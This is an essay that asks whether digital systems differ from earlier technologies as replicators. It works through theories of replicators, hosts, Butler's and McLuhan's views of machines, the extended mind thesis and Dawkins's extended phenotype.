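# Whether digital systems differ from earlier technologies as autonomous replicators

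## What does it mean for a technology to replicate, and to need a host?

In evolutionary theory, a replicator is roughly a thing whose copies give rise to further copies. Genes are the standard example. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he thought natural selection might work on things besides genes. Other writers have since applied it to ideas, computer viruses and technology in general.

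The word "replicate" fits technology awkwardly. There are far more axes, books and engines than there once were, but people made every one of them, and an axe can't make another axe. Digital systems seem different. Programs, data and trained artificial intelligence (AI) models exist as files, a computer can copy a file in moments, and some programs contain commands to copy themselves. Whether such systems could multiply, evolve and last without people depends a good deal on what replication involves and how much outside help the term allows.

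### Replicators

*The Extended Phenotype* (Dawkins, 1982) defines a replicator broadly as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists three properties that Dawkins attached to replicators: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Longevity refers to the type rather than the individual object. A gene loses half of its substance every time it replicates, so no physical gene lasts long, but its sequence can persist through a very long line of copies. Fecundity is the number of copies. Copying fidelity is the share of a structure that survives a copying step unchanged, and small differences in it compound. If nothing repairs the losses, about 37% of the original remains after a hundred steps when each step preserves 99%, and practically nothing remains when each step preserves 90%.

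Dawkins drew two distinctions to sort the many things this definition covers. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, while a passive one does not. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) give a DNA molecule that has some effect on the organism as an example of an active replicator, and a section of DNA that the cell never transcribes as an example of a passive one. Dawkins also separated germ-line replicators, which could be the ancestors of an endless line of copies, from dead-end replicators, which could not. A gene in a sperm cell is germ-line even if that sperm never fertilises an egg, because the distinction depends only on potential. Most of the genes in a body are dead ends, because their cells divide only a limited number of times.

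Both distinctions apply to technology. If an office photocopies every sheet in a drawer without looking at them, each sheet is a passive replicator. If the staff copy only the sheets they find useful, each sheet is an active replicator, because its text affects how many copies it gets. A film on a disc that nobody can copy is a dead end, but the master recording at the factory is not. From here on, "replicator" means the active kind, because selection can act only on things whose structure affects their copying.

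The word "copy" still needs a definition. Robert Aunger, an anthropologist, counts genes, computer viruses, prions (misfolded proteins that convert normal ones) and memes (Dawkins's word for units of culture that people pass on by imitation) among the known replicators. He admits that a definition covering all of them has been hard to find. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000) counts Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X helped to produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity.

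The causal half of the test decides most cases. A child's thumb resembles a parent's, but the parent's thumb plays at most a marginal part in shaping it, so thumbs fail the test. An axe passes if a smith made it by measuring an older axe. Two cars from the same production line are not replicates of each other, since both get their shape from the same designs and tooling. A computer file passes easily because the machine reads the old file to write the new one.

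### Interactors

The thing that gets copied and the thing that succeeds or fails in the world are often different. Dawkins called the thing that succeeds or fails a vehicle. An organism, for example, is a vehicle that genes help to build, and its success spreads those genes. The philosopher David Hull preferred the term "interactor", because "vehicle" suggests a passive container controlled by genes. Hull defined a replicator as something that "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications", and an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, with results that determine which replicators leave more copies.

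Godfrey-Smith illustrates replicators and interactors with the moths that evolved darker colouring in industrial districts. The genes for colour are the replicators, and the whole moths are the interactors. One entity can also be both. Hull counted whole organisms that reproduce asexually as replicators, and Godfrey-Smith agrees, but Dawkins held that only their genomes qualify.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore points out in *Temes* that nobody copies the individual cars that leave a factory, but the cars compete for buyers, and a popular model leads the factory to make more from the same template. On Hull's scheme, the car is an interactor. For a self-copying program, the stored code is the replicator and the running program is the interactor, which either gets past the passwords, security software and other programs it encounters or is stopped by them.

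### When copying amounts to evolution

A thing can replicate without evolving. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions usually given for evolution by natural selection: the members of a population vary, the variants differ in how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause that difference.

If two versions of a program start out equally common and every copy leaves three copies per round, each original has 59,049 descendants after ten rounds, but the versions are still equally common, so there has been no selection. If one version leaves three copies per round and the other only two, the first outnumbers the second by about 58 to 1 after ten rounds. This is selection, but it stops once the weaker version is gone unless new variants keep appearing. If each round of copying scrambled whatever distinguished the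 two versions, neither could build up a lead. Very accurate copying preserves what works but supplies few new variants.

Evolution doesn't strictly need replicators either. Godfrey-Smith argues that it is enough for offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population. Biologists measure this resemblance as heritability, which in simple cases is the slope of the line relating the offspring's average trait to their parents' trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats exact replication as the special case in which the slope is 1, provided the environment doesn't vary. If the average size in a population is 10, the individuals that breed average 14, and the slope is one half, then their offspring average 12. Average size rises even though no offspring need be an exact copy of its parent.

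So a program might copy itself for years without evolving, and a line of machines might change by selection without faithful copying. In a third case, changes accumulate but people think them up. Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, put the computer viruses of the time in this class. Programmers invented ever more devious versions, much as a car designer derives this year's model from last year's, and Dawkins did not count that as evolution in the strict sense. He added that the difference might not matter much to how well the viruses eventually performed. He may well be right about performance, but the difference matters a great deal for autonomy, because a virus that improves only when programmers work on it will stop improving if they lose interest.

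### Hosts

These definitions don't require a replicator to do its own copying. Dawkins has often described genes as replicating themselves, but Lewontin objected that a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes, using the old ones as models. Godfrey-Smith thinks the phrase "self-replicating" has misled people, even if a defender can reply that it is only colourful and that every biologist knows about the machinery. He suggests that "replicatee" would often be the better word, and compares a gene to a page on a photocopier, which accounts for what appears on the copy but could never make the copy by itself.

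The objection seems correct. If genes need outside machinery, then needing it cannot disqualify a book or a program from being a replicator. The remaining questions are which machinery each one needs and where it comes from.

A host here is whatever supplies the copying machinery and resources that a replicator uses but does not make, as a cell does for a virus. Viruses skip most of the growth and construction that other reproduction involves by exploiting cells that already do it, which Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction. Bacteria, at the other extreme, more or less copy themselves in the right surroundings.

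According to Dawkins, a hospitable host copies information accurately and carries out instructions contained in that information. Cells and computers are very good at both. Human brains are less reliable at both, though he guesses that they copy about as accurately as an RNA virus does. A photocopier can only copy. It can reproduce a sheet with the words "make ten more of these", but a person has to read the sheet and press the button. A computer can carry out the equivalent instruction itself, which makes self-copying programs possible.

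Such a program has hosts at two levels. The first is the computer, which stores the code, runs it and writes the copies. The second is the people and industries that the computer itself depends on. People design and manufacture the chips, generate the electricity, and replace disks and fans when they wear out. Blackmore expects machines to take over more and more of the copying and selecting of information, but grants that people are still needed "to run the power stations".

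A virus is assured of a supply of host cells in a way that a program is not assured of a supply of computers. The host cell belongs to an organism that finds its own food, repairs its own tissue and reproduces, all without the virus's help. Organisms have done this for as long as there have been cells.

### Three ways of depending on people

People can therefore be necessary to a replicator in three separate ways. They may copy it, produce variants and choose among them, or supply energy, hardware and repair. This division combines distinctions that different writers draw for their own purposes, and is not standard in the literature. Blackmore separates copying from variation and selection, and mentions the power supply as a further need. Dawkins separates viruses and worms, which contain instructions for their own duplication, from Trojan horses, destructive programs that spread because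 people find them appealing and pass them on. Godfrey-Smith uses the example of a photocopier to separate what the page contributes from what its surroundings contribute.

A printed recipe, a computer worm and a cold virus show how the three kinds of dependence combine. A worm is a complete program that spreads over a network, whereas a computer virus attaches itself to other programs.

| | Copying | Variation and selection | Supply |
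|---|---|---|---|
| Printed recipe | People copy it, by hand or with a machine | Cooks alter recipes and pass on the ones they like | People make the paper and the presses; a finished page needs almost nothing |
| Computer worm | Computers copy it by running its code | Programmers write new versions; some versions spread better than others | People build, power and repair the computers and networks |
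| Cold virus | The infected person's cells copy it | Copying errors create variants; some variants spread better than others | The infected person's body provides energy and materials |

The recipe depends on people for copying and for nearly all of its variation and selection. A misprint can introduce an unintended change, but a cook still has to like the result for the change to be passed on. The recipe does best on supply, because a page in a dry cupboard can last for generations without power or maintenance, although it makes no copies there.

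Once someone has released a worm, no person has to pass it on. By Dawkins's account, the Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged around 6,000 computers within 24 hours, and its copies multiplied exponentially without anyone choosing to forward them. Selection is harder to classify. Programmers wrote the variants Dawkins had in mind, but not all of the selection was deliberate. He notes that a virus that wrecks every machine immediately won't reach many machines. People who defend their computers also select among such programs without meaning to breed them, somewhat as predators do with moths. The worm still needs working computers, and people provide all of them.

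"Without people" can mean without human bodies or without human labour and decisions. The cold virus depends completely on people in the first sense, because it cannot multiply without human cells, but it needs none of their work, skill or consent. A computer worm does not need human bodies, but the machines it runs on take a great deal of human labour. The second sense is the relevant one for whether a technology could do without people, and in that sense the cold virus is independent in all three columns.

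The question "Can it replicate without us?" therefore has three parts, and a yes to one does not determine the answers to the others. The 1988 worm could copy itself without people, but it needed them to write new variants and to keep its host computers supplied. The three parts also matter over different lengths of time. A worm can make thousands of copies in a day without help, and it doesn't matter that day that the computers will need new parts in a few years. Over a century, the supply of parts would matter more than anything in the code.

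## Have machines always reproduced through people?

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English writer and sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied its ideas to steam engines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that followed the animals, as the animals had followed the plants.

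Butler already described how machines depend on people, who deliver their young, feed them, repair them when they are sick, and turn the dead ones into new machines. Delivering the young is help with copying, and most of the rest is help with supply. He also says that selection for usefulness to people has done among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. His example of descent is the watch, which developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He writes that until machines develop reproductive organs, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species".

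Butler wavers on whether machines will ever reproduce without people. He says the delivery of young machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he grants that they may develop reproductive organs after all, because people have an interest in developing them and would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine in the world. It isn't clear how much of this he meant. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, note that commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. The argument can be judged without knowing his intent.

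### The clover and the bumblebee

Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, Butler gave a better answer to the problem of machines' missing reproductive organs. Three chapters consist largely of extracts from an imaginary treatise against machines, which the narrator claims to have translated. The first, *The Book of the Machines* (1872), raises the objection that machines have nothing like a reproductive system and replies that the absence is "only apparent".

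Butler's case rests on red clover, which needs insects to carry pollen from one flower to another. Growers in New Zealand could not produce red-clover seed commercially until bumblebees arrived from abroad. Yet nobody concludes that red clover lacks a reproductive system. He counts the bumblebee as part of that system, and by the same reasoning people can be part of a steam engine's.

Butler also gives up the idea that a thing must make its own copy. As Taylor and Dorin recount, he points to ant colonies, where only some members breed, and compares a complicated machine to "a city or society". A lathe can't make another lathe by itself, but a town full of lathes, furnaces and steam hammers can. Butler observes that other machines had helped make nearly every machine of his day.

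The clover argument does show that an engine can count as reproducing even though it needs a helper, as a gene does. Taylor and Dorin generalize the point in their opening chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, writing that "No system is truly self-reproducing". Copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment.

Still, helpers can do different amounts of the work. In a later chapter, *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin describe a trade-off. A machine can be simpler if it leaves more of its reproduction to its surroundings. A machine that controls more of the process itself has to be more complex, but it can reproduce in a wider range of places. An axe's surroundings include people who will dig the ore, smelt it, forge the head and carve the handle, so axes can become numerous despite being simple.

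Clover depends on the bee much less than a steam engine depends on people. It builds its own roots, flowers and seeds from soil, air and sunlight, and needs the bee only to carry pollen. A steam engine builds no part of itself. In this respect it is closer to a virus, but even a virus carries instructions that its host cell can read. Clover shows that something can need help and still reproduce, but comparing the engine to it overstates the engine's part in its own reproduction.

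### Livestock, parasites or limbs

Butler changed his mind several times about what people gain by helping machines reproduce. In 1863 he expected machines to rule people but care for them kindly, as people care for horses and cattle, because the machines would need them.

By the time of *Erewhon*, Butler was describing machines as parasites that had "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests" (quoted in Taylor and Dorin). People profit from better machines, so they put labour and thought into making them "breed better and better", even if no one cares about the machines' welfare. Butler also feared that machines would level out differences in human strength, so that natural selection would stop acting on those differences and the human body might dwindle to a rudiment. This fear is speculative, but his economic argument describes fairly well how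 a manufacturer decides what to build next.

Machines depend on people to the same extent whether they are parasites or partners. In the same way, a tapeworm, which harms its host, needs that host as much as clover needs the bees that pollinate it.

Between the letter and the novel, Butler tried out a third view that is harder to reconcile with the other two. In an 1865 essay, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he described tools as limbs that people had added to their bodies, and called his contemporaries "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". On this view, a spade is part of a person, not a member of a rival species. Like an arm, it doesn't reproduce by itself, and spades become more numerous because more people have the habit of making them.

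The media theorist Marshall McLuhan held both pictures at once. He defined a medium as any extension of a human faculty. Mechanical technologies had extended the body in space, and electric technology, he thought, had extended the central nervous system. He believed that people fail to recognise these extensions as their own, and he explained why with the myth of Narcissus. In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan (1964) points out that Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person, rather than falling in love with himself. The name shares a root with "narcosis", and the reflection, as an extension of Narcissus, numbed him until he merely responded to his own image.

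McLuhan calls someone in this state a "servomechanism", an engineer's term for a device that keeps correcting itself to follow a signal, as a ship's steering gear follows the wheel. He reverses the usual relationship, so that the person follows the technology, as an executive follows his clock or a cowboy his horse. McLuhan argues that by using technologies constantly, "we relate ourselves to them as servomechanisms".

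Tools keep changing their users, who in turn keep finding new ways to change the tools. McLuhan therefore compares people to bees, writing that "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world", as the bee is for plants. People enable machines to multiply and take new forms, and they receive wealth in return, much as the bee receives nectar. Butler used the bee to show that machines have a reproductive system, while McLuhan was more interested in how serving machines affects people.

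McLuhan did not think this began with electricity. Elsewhere in the book he says that men "have always been the sex organs of the technological world". Electric technology may extend nerves rather than limbs, but it depends on people to reproduce it, just as the coracle, the canoe and typography did.

McLuhan did not think machines were autonomous. He thought it was Narcissus's error to regard our extensions as "really out there and really independent of us", and warned that people who make it will stumble at every technological challenge. The phrase "as it were" in the bee passage should therefore be taken seriously. He offers an image of how people behave around their tools, but doesn't explain what a machine inherits or how anyone could count its offspring. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used the idea of extension more exactly, arguing that some tools are literally parts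 of their users' minds.

### Technologies as symbionts

Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, states directly what McLuhan expressed as an image. In a post on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*, he says that technology should count as "a new class of replicators that procreate or die". He calls lineages of technology "technospecies" and thinks they evolve together with human culture. His book *The Coevolution* (2020) is also about this subject.

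Lee counts a running program, or a set of them, as an individual of a technospecies, and his main example is Wikipedia. It reacts to network signals, runs for a while without attention, takes in electricity, and detects and repairs vandalism. Readers maintain and extend it because they find it useful. Commercial software spreads in a similar way, by earning its users money that pays for more software. People have also come to depend on such systems, as a failure of the banks' computers would show, and Lee calls the relationship a classic symbiosis.

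Wikipedia is an awkward example of a replicator, though. It has many of the features of an organism, but it has grown far more than it has reproduced. The software it runs on is a better example, because thousands of other sites run copies of it. In Hull's terms, the code is the replicator and the working website is the interactor, but Lee tends not to distinguish between them. This doesn't undermine his description of the economic loop, in which useful code benefits the people who maintain it and they make more of it.

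### Do designers differ from bees?

The obvious objection to all these comparisons is that bees do not design clover the way engineers design machines. A bee does mix the genes of clover plants when it carries pollen between them, and it affects which plants leave seed by visiting some flowers more than others. But it does not identify an improvement to clover, such as deeper roots, and then make it, as engineers routinely do with machines.

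Lee discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated software as a standard example of "top-down intelligent design", the opposite of evolution. Dennett illustrated this with a lift controller, whose engineer has foreseen each contingency and chosen each response.

Lee grants that this is true of lifts, but says that a lift controller is an unusually simple program. Programmers built banking systems and smartphones by combining components with their own histories, revising the results for decades and discarding a great deal, rather than by designing each system as a whole. A programmer writes in a language that has outlasted its competitors and uses libraries that other people wrote. Lee concludes that programmers do some design and some animal husbandry, "facilitating sex between software beings by recombining and mutating programs into new ones".

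Breeders also choose which wheat and dogs to breed, and no one disputes that wheat and dogs reproduce. Lee also compares market competition to predation. From about 1995, Microsoft included Internet Explorer free with every copy of Windows in a deliberate attempt to eliminate rival browsers, and few survived. Lee relates this to Andrew Parker's theory of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago. Parker proposed that the evolution of eyes made predation possible and so started an arms race. Lee argues that if species shaped by predators count as products of evolution, then so do species shaped by customers and competitors.

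Two writers have described the history of boats in Darwinian terms but given people different roles in it, which makes boats a good test of this reply. In an 1860 review of Darwin, which Taylor and Dorin reprint in part, the American botanist Asa Gray attributes nearly everything to people. Variation occurs when a man fits a new rig or rudder to an old boat, and selection occurs when people choose the best sorts for each use. Gray adds that "if boats could engender", the changes would pass to their offspring as they do in domestic cattle.

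In 1908, the French philosopher Alain argued that the sea fashions the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is copied from another boat, he says in a passage that Lee quotes by way of Dennett, but a badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so no one copies it.

Alain's point is strong, and it applies to technology much older than computers. People never had complete control over selection. A shipwright's preference for a certain hull won't keep it afloat. But the sea can only sink or spare boats that shipwrights have already built. Lee's predators are limited in the same way. A hawk that catches the slower mice changes what mice are like over time, but it doesn't produce new mice.

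The reply about breeders deals well with selection but less well with variation. A traditional breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, or cross two animals and hope for one, whereas an engineer can create a variant to solve a particular problem. Lee concedes that human decisions strongly influence how software develops, and settles on the term "facilitated evolution".

Whether that counts as evolution depends partly on the definition. Lewontin's three conditions don't restrict where variants come from, so designed variants qualify as well as accidental ones. Dawkins uses the word more strictly and excludes designed variants. A more useful test of independence is whether reproduction continues without people. A herd keeps breeding without its owner, but a car factory without workers or managers soon stops producing cars, however the model came about.

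### Technology as a whole

One response is that the comparison focuses on single technologies, although it is the whole system of them that grows and persists. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls this system the "technium". His *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* describes four ways in which it gains independence.

Large systems have momentum. The American electricity network has used the same voltages and frequencies since 1900. Technologies also create needs for other technologies. In an example Kelly borrows from the historian David Landes, textile machinery increased the demand for steam engines and coal, the engines and machines required iron, and the need to transport all of these led to railways and steamships. Engineers also deliberately build autonomy into devices, from rice cookers that switch themselves on to cars that steer themselves.

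Kelly puts most weight on self-organisation, the tendency of complicated networks to settle into stable patterns that no one planned. His evidence includes a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, in which small pieces of computer logic combine into larger "machines" that can do tasks such as sorting numbers. Arthur ran it repeatedly with the pieces randomly mixed, and stable patterns of complex machines kept emerging.

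All this makes a good case that no individual controls technology, but not that technology could do without people altogether. The textile mills "needed" coal in the sense that mill owners bought it and miners dug it up. Arthur's simulation has no miners or mill owners, so we can't use it to judge whether a real economy could do without them. Kelly also mentions the Roman aqueduct at Segovia, which carried water for about 75 generations, but this is a remarkable example of durability rather than reproduction.

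Kelly argues that societies hardly ever lose a technology, but he lists a few exceptions. One is Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon that burned on water. Only a few people knew the recipe, which was a military secret, and it disappeared at some point in the Middle Ages. Kelly tells the story to show how rare such losses are, but it also illustrates that most technologies survive because many people know how to make them and want to keep doing so.

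### Machines without the helper

Others, some of them writing before Butler, imagined machines that would not need this help. Taylor and Dorin sort self-reproducing machines by what their descendants are like. "Standard-replicators" only make faithful copies of themselves. "Evo-replicators" pass on variations, so natural selection can improve them. "Maker-replicators" can manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves, and engineers who work on them usually try to prevent them from evolving.

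John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor, proposed maker-replicators in 1833. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes his plan for a society in which wind, waves, tides and sunlight would power all the work. Only the first machines would cost anything, because they would make the rest. Etzler based his budget on a tenfold increase each year, which would turn one machine into 100,000 in five years. Evolution played no part in his scheme, which predated Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* by 26 years, so the hundred-thousandth machine would be the same as the first.

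In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in which he imagined a machine that could make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly through accidents, and those that could most easily "supply themselves" with fuel would tend to stay active longest. The machines would not need people for copying, variation, selection or fuel. Taylor and Dorin count this among the first extended accounts of an evo-replicator. Marshall offered it as a thought experiment about minds and had no plan to build such a machine.

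Marshall's machine differs from an axe in a way that Butler's steam engine does not. If people count as part of a machine's reproductive system, then axes, books, engines and software all reproduce, and always have. That may be a reasonable way to talk about technology, but it doesn't distinguish digital systems from earlier ones. Lee says that technological replicators can "live" for a while independently of humans, but he is distinguishing them from memes, and he adds that Wikipedia relies on people for its long-term survival. An eight-day clock also runs for a week unattended, and neither example involves making copies. Digital systems would differ from earlier technologies if they no longer needed people for copying, for variation and selection, or for supply.

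Butler saw that machines might stop needing human help one task at a time. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, he wrote in *The Book of the Machines*, the second hears the first only through its driver's ears. He expected machines to do the hearing themselves one day. Automatic equipment can now stop a train without the driver hearing anything, but people still build the trains.

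## If our tools are part of our minds, can they exist without us?

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) take the idea of extension more literally than McLuhan did. They argue that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind in the same sense that the person's memories are. If a phone were part of its owner's mind in this sense, it would seem odd to ask whether phones could ever exist without people.

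### Otto's notebook

The argument in "The Extended Mind" begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their heads, but about 300 to rotate it on the screen with a button, including the time needed to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to move it into position.

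Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job that would clearly count as thinking in the head, it is part of the thinking.

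The principle covers processes, such as rotating a shape. Gertler, another philosopher, considers the next step more contentious because it places beliefs outside the head as well. Clark and Chalmers argue for it with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he needs to know. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

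Even before she thought about it, Inga surely believed the museum was on 53rd Street, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, which does for him what memory does for Inga. They add a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men appear to have different beliefs even though nothing in their heads differs.

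Otto might lose the notebook, and he can't read it in the shower or in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and that drink or a careless surgeon could damage it. Brief interruptions don't matter if the information is normally there when its owner needs it.

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make the notebook count as part of Otto's mind. Otto uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant. He can readily access what is in it, and he automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs subliminally, but they regard the other three features as crucial.

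A guidebook that someone consults once does not meet these conditions. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not meet several of them for most people, although some files on a person's own computer might qualify.

### Being connected to a mind and being part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa begin their criticism in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a riddle. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to that mind, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, make it contract but are not part of it.

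Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is mental depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve some representations that don't get their meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way. People can't similarly agree on what a group of neurons will mean, because nobody can pick out the right neurons. Tools also handle information differently from brains and from one another, so Adams and Aizawa doubt that psychologists could find laws that cover both brains and DVD players. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept it is logically possible for minds to extend into tools but deny that any do.

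Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa in the same book, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, with a riddle of his own. Why did the V4 neuron, a cell in the visual part of a monkey's brain, think that there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. The answer is absurd because single neurons don't think, yet the neuron is part of a system that does. Clark says his claim was that the right kind of coupling makes a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not that it makes the notebook itself think. He also asks how, other than by coupling, anyone could tell which mind a suitable part belongs to.

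Clark's reply deals with the pencil, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes a mind from other systems with parts. Fred Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled answer to that either. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they add the demanding condition that the whole system must engage in meaningful activity and take responsibility for it. It isn't obvious that Otto and his notebook do this together, rather than Otto doing it with the notebook's help.

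### From "part of us" to "nothing without us"

Clark and Chalmers don't claim that technology needs people in order to exist. Their thesis does seem to invite an argument for that conclusion, however, which would run as follows:

1. Digital systems are parts of human minds.
2. No part of a human mind can exist without a human being.
3. Therefore, digital systems cannot exist without human beings.
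4. Anything that cannot exist without human beings cannot be copied, evolve or persist without them.
5. Therefore, digital systems cannot be copied, evolve or persist without human beings.

Adams and Aizawa would reject premise 1 for every present-day tool, and even Clark and Chalmers would reject it for most digital systems. A program that backs up a company's records every night, for example, never met the conditions that Otto's notebook meets, because nobody consults it before acting and most of the staff may not know it exists. A computer worm is an even clearer case, since the owners of the infected machines would get rid of it if they could. In his reply, Clark stresses that he and Chalmers never claimed that extended minds were common, only that they would occur in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine.

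Premise 2 is ambiguous. There can't be a tenant without a landlord, but the person who is a tenant can live without one. Similarly, nothing can be part of Otto's mind unless Otto has a mind, but the object that is now part of his mind can exist without him. If Otto dies and a relative puts the notebook in a drawer, it stops being part of a mind, but the address is still on the page.

Clark and Chalmers give an example that illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. Fish swim efficiently partly by using swirls in the water, some of which they make with their tails. Clark and Chalmers describe the fish and the swirls as a single swimming machine. But the water was there before the fish, and some of the swirls come from currents hitting rocks.

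A defender of the argument could reply that a notebook's marks mean something only because people read them in a certain way, so without readers there would be paper and ink but no address. Elsewhere in their dispute with Clark, Adams and Aizawa point out that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but that this explains where the images came from, not what gives them their meaning now. Similarly, Otto's notebook would not contain the address if he hadn't written it, but that doesn't show that the writing still needs him.

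A pattern could be copied even if its meaning disappeared with its last reader. A photocopier reproduces an address as well as it reproduces a scribble, and a processor carries out a program's instructions whether or not anyone understands them. The defender may still be right about meaning, in that an address nobody can read is perhaps no longer an address.

An object is part of a person's mind because of how that person uses it, so a copy of the object isn't automatically part of their mind too. Suppose that Otto's doctor photocopies every page of his notebook and locks the copy in a cabinet. The copy contains the same information, but it isn't part of Otto's mind, because he never uses it. The same is true of a phone and its backup.

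The extended mind thesis therefore concerns what a device is while someone is using it, not whether the device can be copied without a user. It does help explain why people copy some devices more than others. Halpin (2022), in *The Co-Evolution of the Extended Mind and the Internet*, argues that selection has favoured technologies that people can rely on as parts of their thinking. He says these technologies must be portable, dependable, helpful and well adapted to their users. For example, owning a French dictionary doesn't amount to knowing French if the owner can't find the words quickly enough to answer a question.

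Halpin's main example is online maps. Of the many available, Google Maps became detailed and fast enough for people to use in daily life, and its use grew enormously. Apple adopted the same principles as closely as it could, while MapQuest did not adapt and fell into disuse. Human users did most of the selecting, but the maps depended on them for selection because of how the market for maps works, not because of the nature of minds. A program that spread without users would not have to suit them.

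### Beaver dams and phones

Biologists have another way of extending an organism beyond its skin, based more on copying. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as tail shape. Dawkins proposed that genes can also have an extended phenotype, meaning effects outside the body that influence whether those genes are copied.

Beavers illustrate his idea. A version of a gene that leads a beaver to build a slightly better dam may give it a pond with more safety and easier access to food. The beaver then leaves more offspring, many of which inherit that version of the gene. As Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe the standard account, selection favoured the gene versions for building dams over alternatives that have since died out. They contrast this account with the study of niche construction, which emphasises that organisms also change their surroundings and thus the selection that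 acts on them.

The dam comparison supports the claim that our tools depend on us much better than Otto's notebook does. Dams don't reproduce themselves; new beavers build new dams. If beavers died out, the remaining dams would eventually collapse and nothing would replace them. If computers were to people as dams are to beavers, computers would depend on the copying of human genes.

However, Dawkins himself limited the idea in a way that excludes computers. In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), he holds that an artefact counts only if variations in it affect the copying of the genes behind it. Suppose two engineers carry different versions of a gene, and one of them designs a better phone. The phone sells well and the company makes millions more, but that engineer's version of the gene doesn't become more common unless, for example, a large bonus leads the engineer to have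 more children.

A beaver's dam passes Dawkins's test because the gene, the dam and the number of offspring vary together. Human genes help build the brains and hands that design phones, but people who don't design phones share those genes. The difference between a good phone and a bad one does not normally come from a difference in the designers' genes, and it is not connected to how many children the designers have.

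The philosopher Armin Schulz argues in *Overextension* against using the extended phenotype to support the extended mind, because the two theories have different structures and motivations, even though both reject the skin as an important boundary. The examples support his argument. A dam affects the copying of beaver genes, but nobody needs to think that it is part of a beaver's mind. Otto's notebook has no evident effect on whether his genes spread, even if it is part of his mind.

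Halpin nevertheless tries to join the two, suggesting that technology essential to reproducing a replicator deserves consideration as part of that replicator's extended phenotype. This seems too broad. A baby, and therefore its genes, may need a hospital incubator to survive, but differences between incubators don't come from differences between babies' genes. Halpin also concedes that nobody knows what the replicators of technology are, which makes his rule difficult to apply to a computer.

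### Whose extension is a computer?

If a computer isn't an extension of its designer's genes, it might still be an extension of something else. Dawkins's extended phenotype includes more than the things animals build. *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, a piece on his website, describes an imaginary research centre with one wing for a museum of animal artefacts, one for studying action at a distance, such as the effects of animals' signals, and one for studying parasites. The scientists in the parasite wing treat changes in a host's behaviour as traits of the parasite's genes.

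Dawkins's parasite examples offer the closest parallel to a self-copying program. Changing a line of the program's code may make infected computers behave differently, for instance by contacting more machines, and this can affect how many copies of the code there are. Variations in the computer's behaviour then depend on variations in the code and affect its copying. If code can stand in for genes, an analogy that is not part of his original definition, an infected computer meets his test for an extended phenotype of the program. It would be an extension of the software, and no person's genes would be involved.

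*The extended phenotypes* (2015), which compares Dawkins's theory with niche construction, reasonably objects that his account of parasites leaves out the host's own bodily systems, without which the parasite's genes could not exist. A self-copying program likewise depends on hardware that it did not make.

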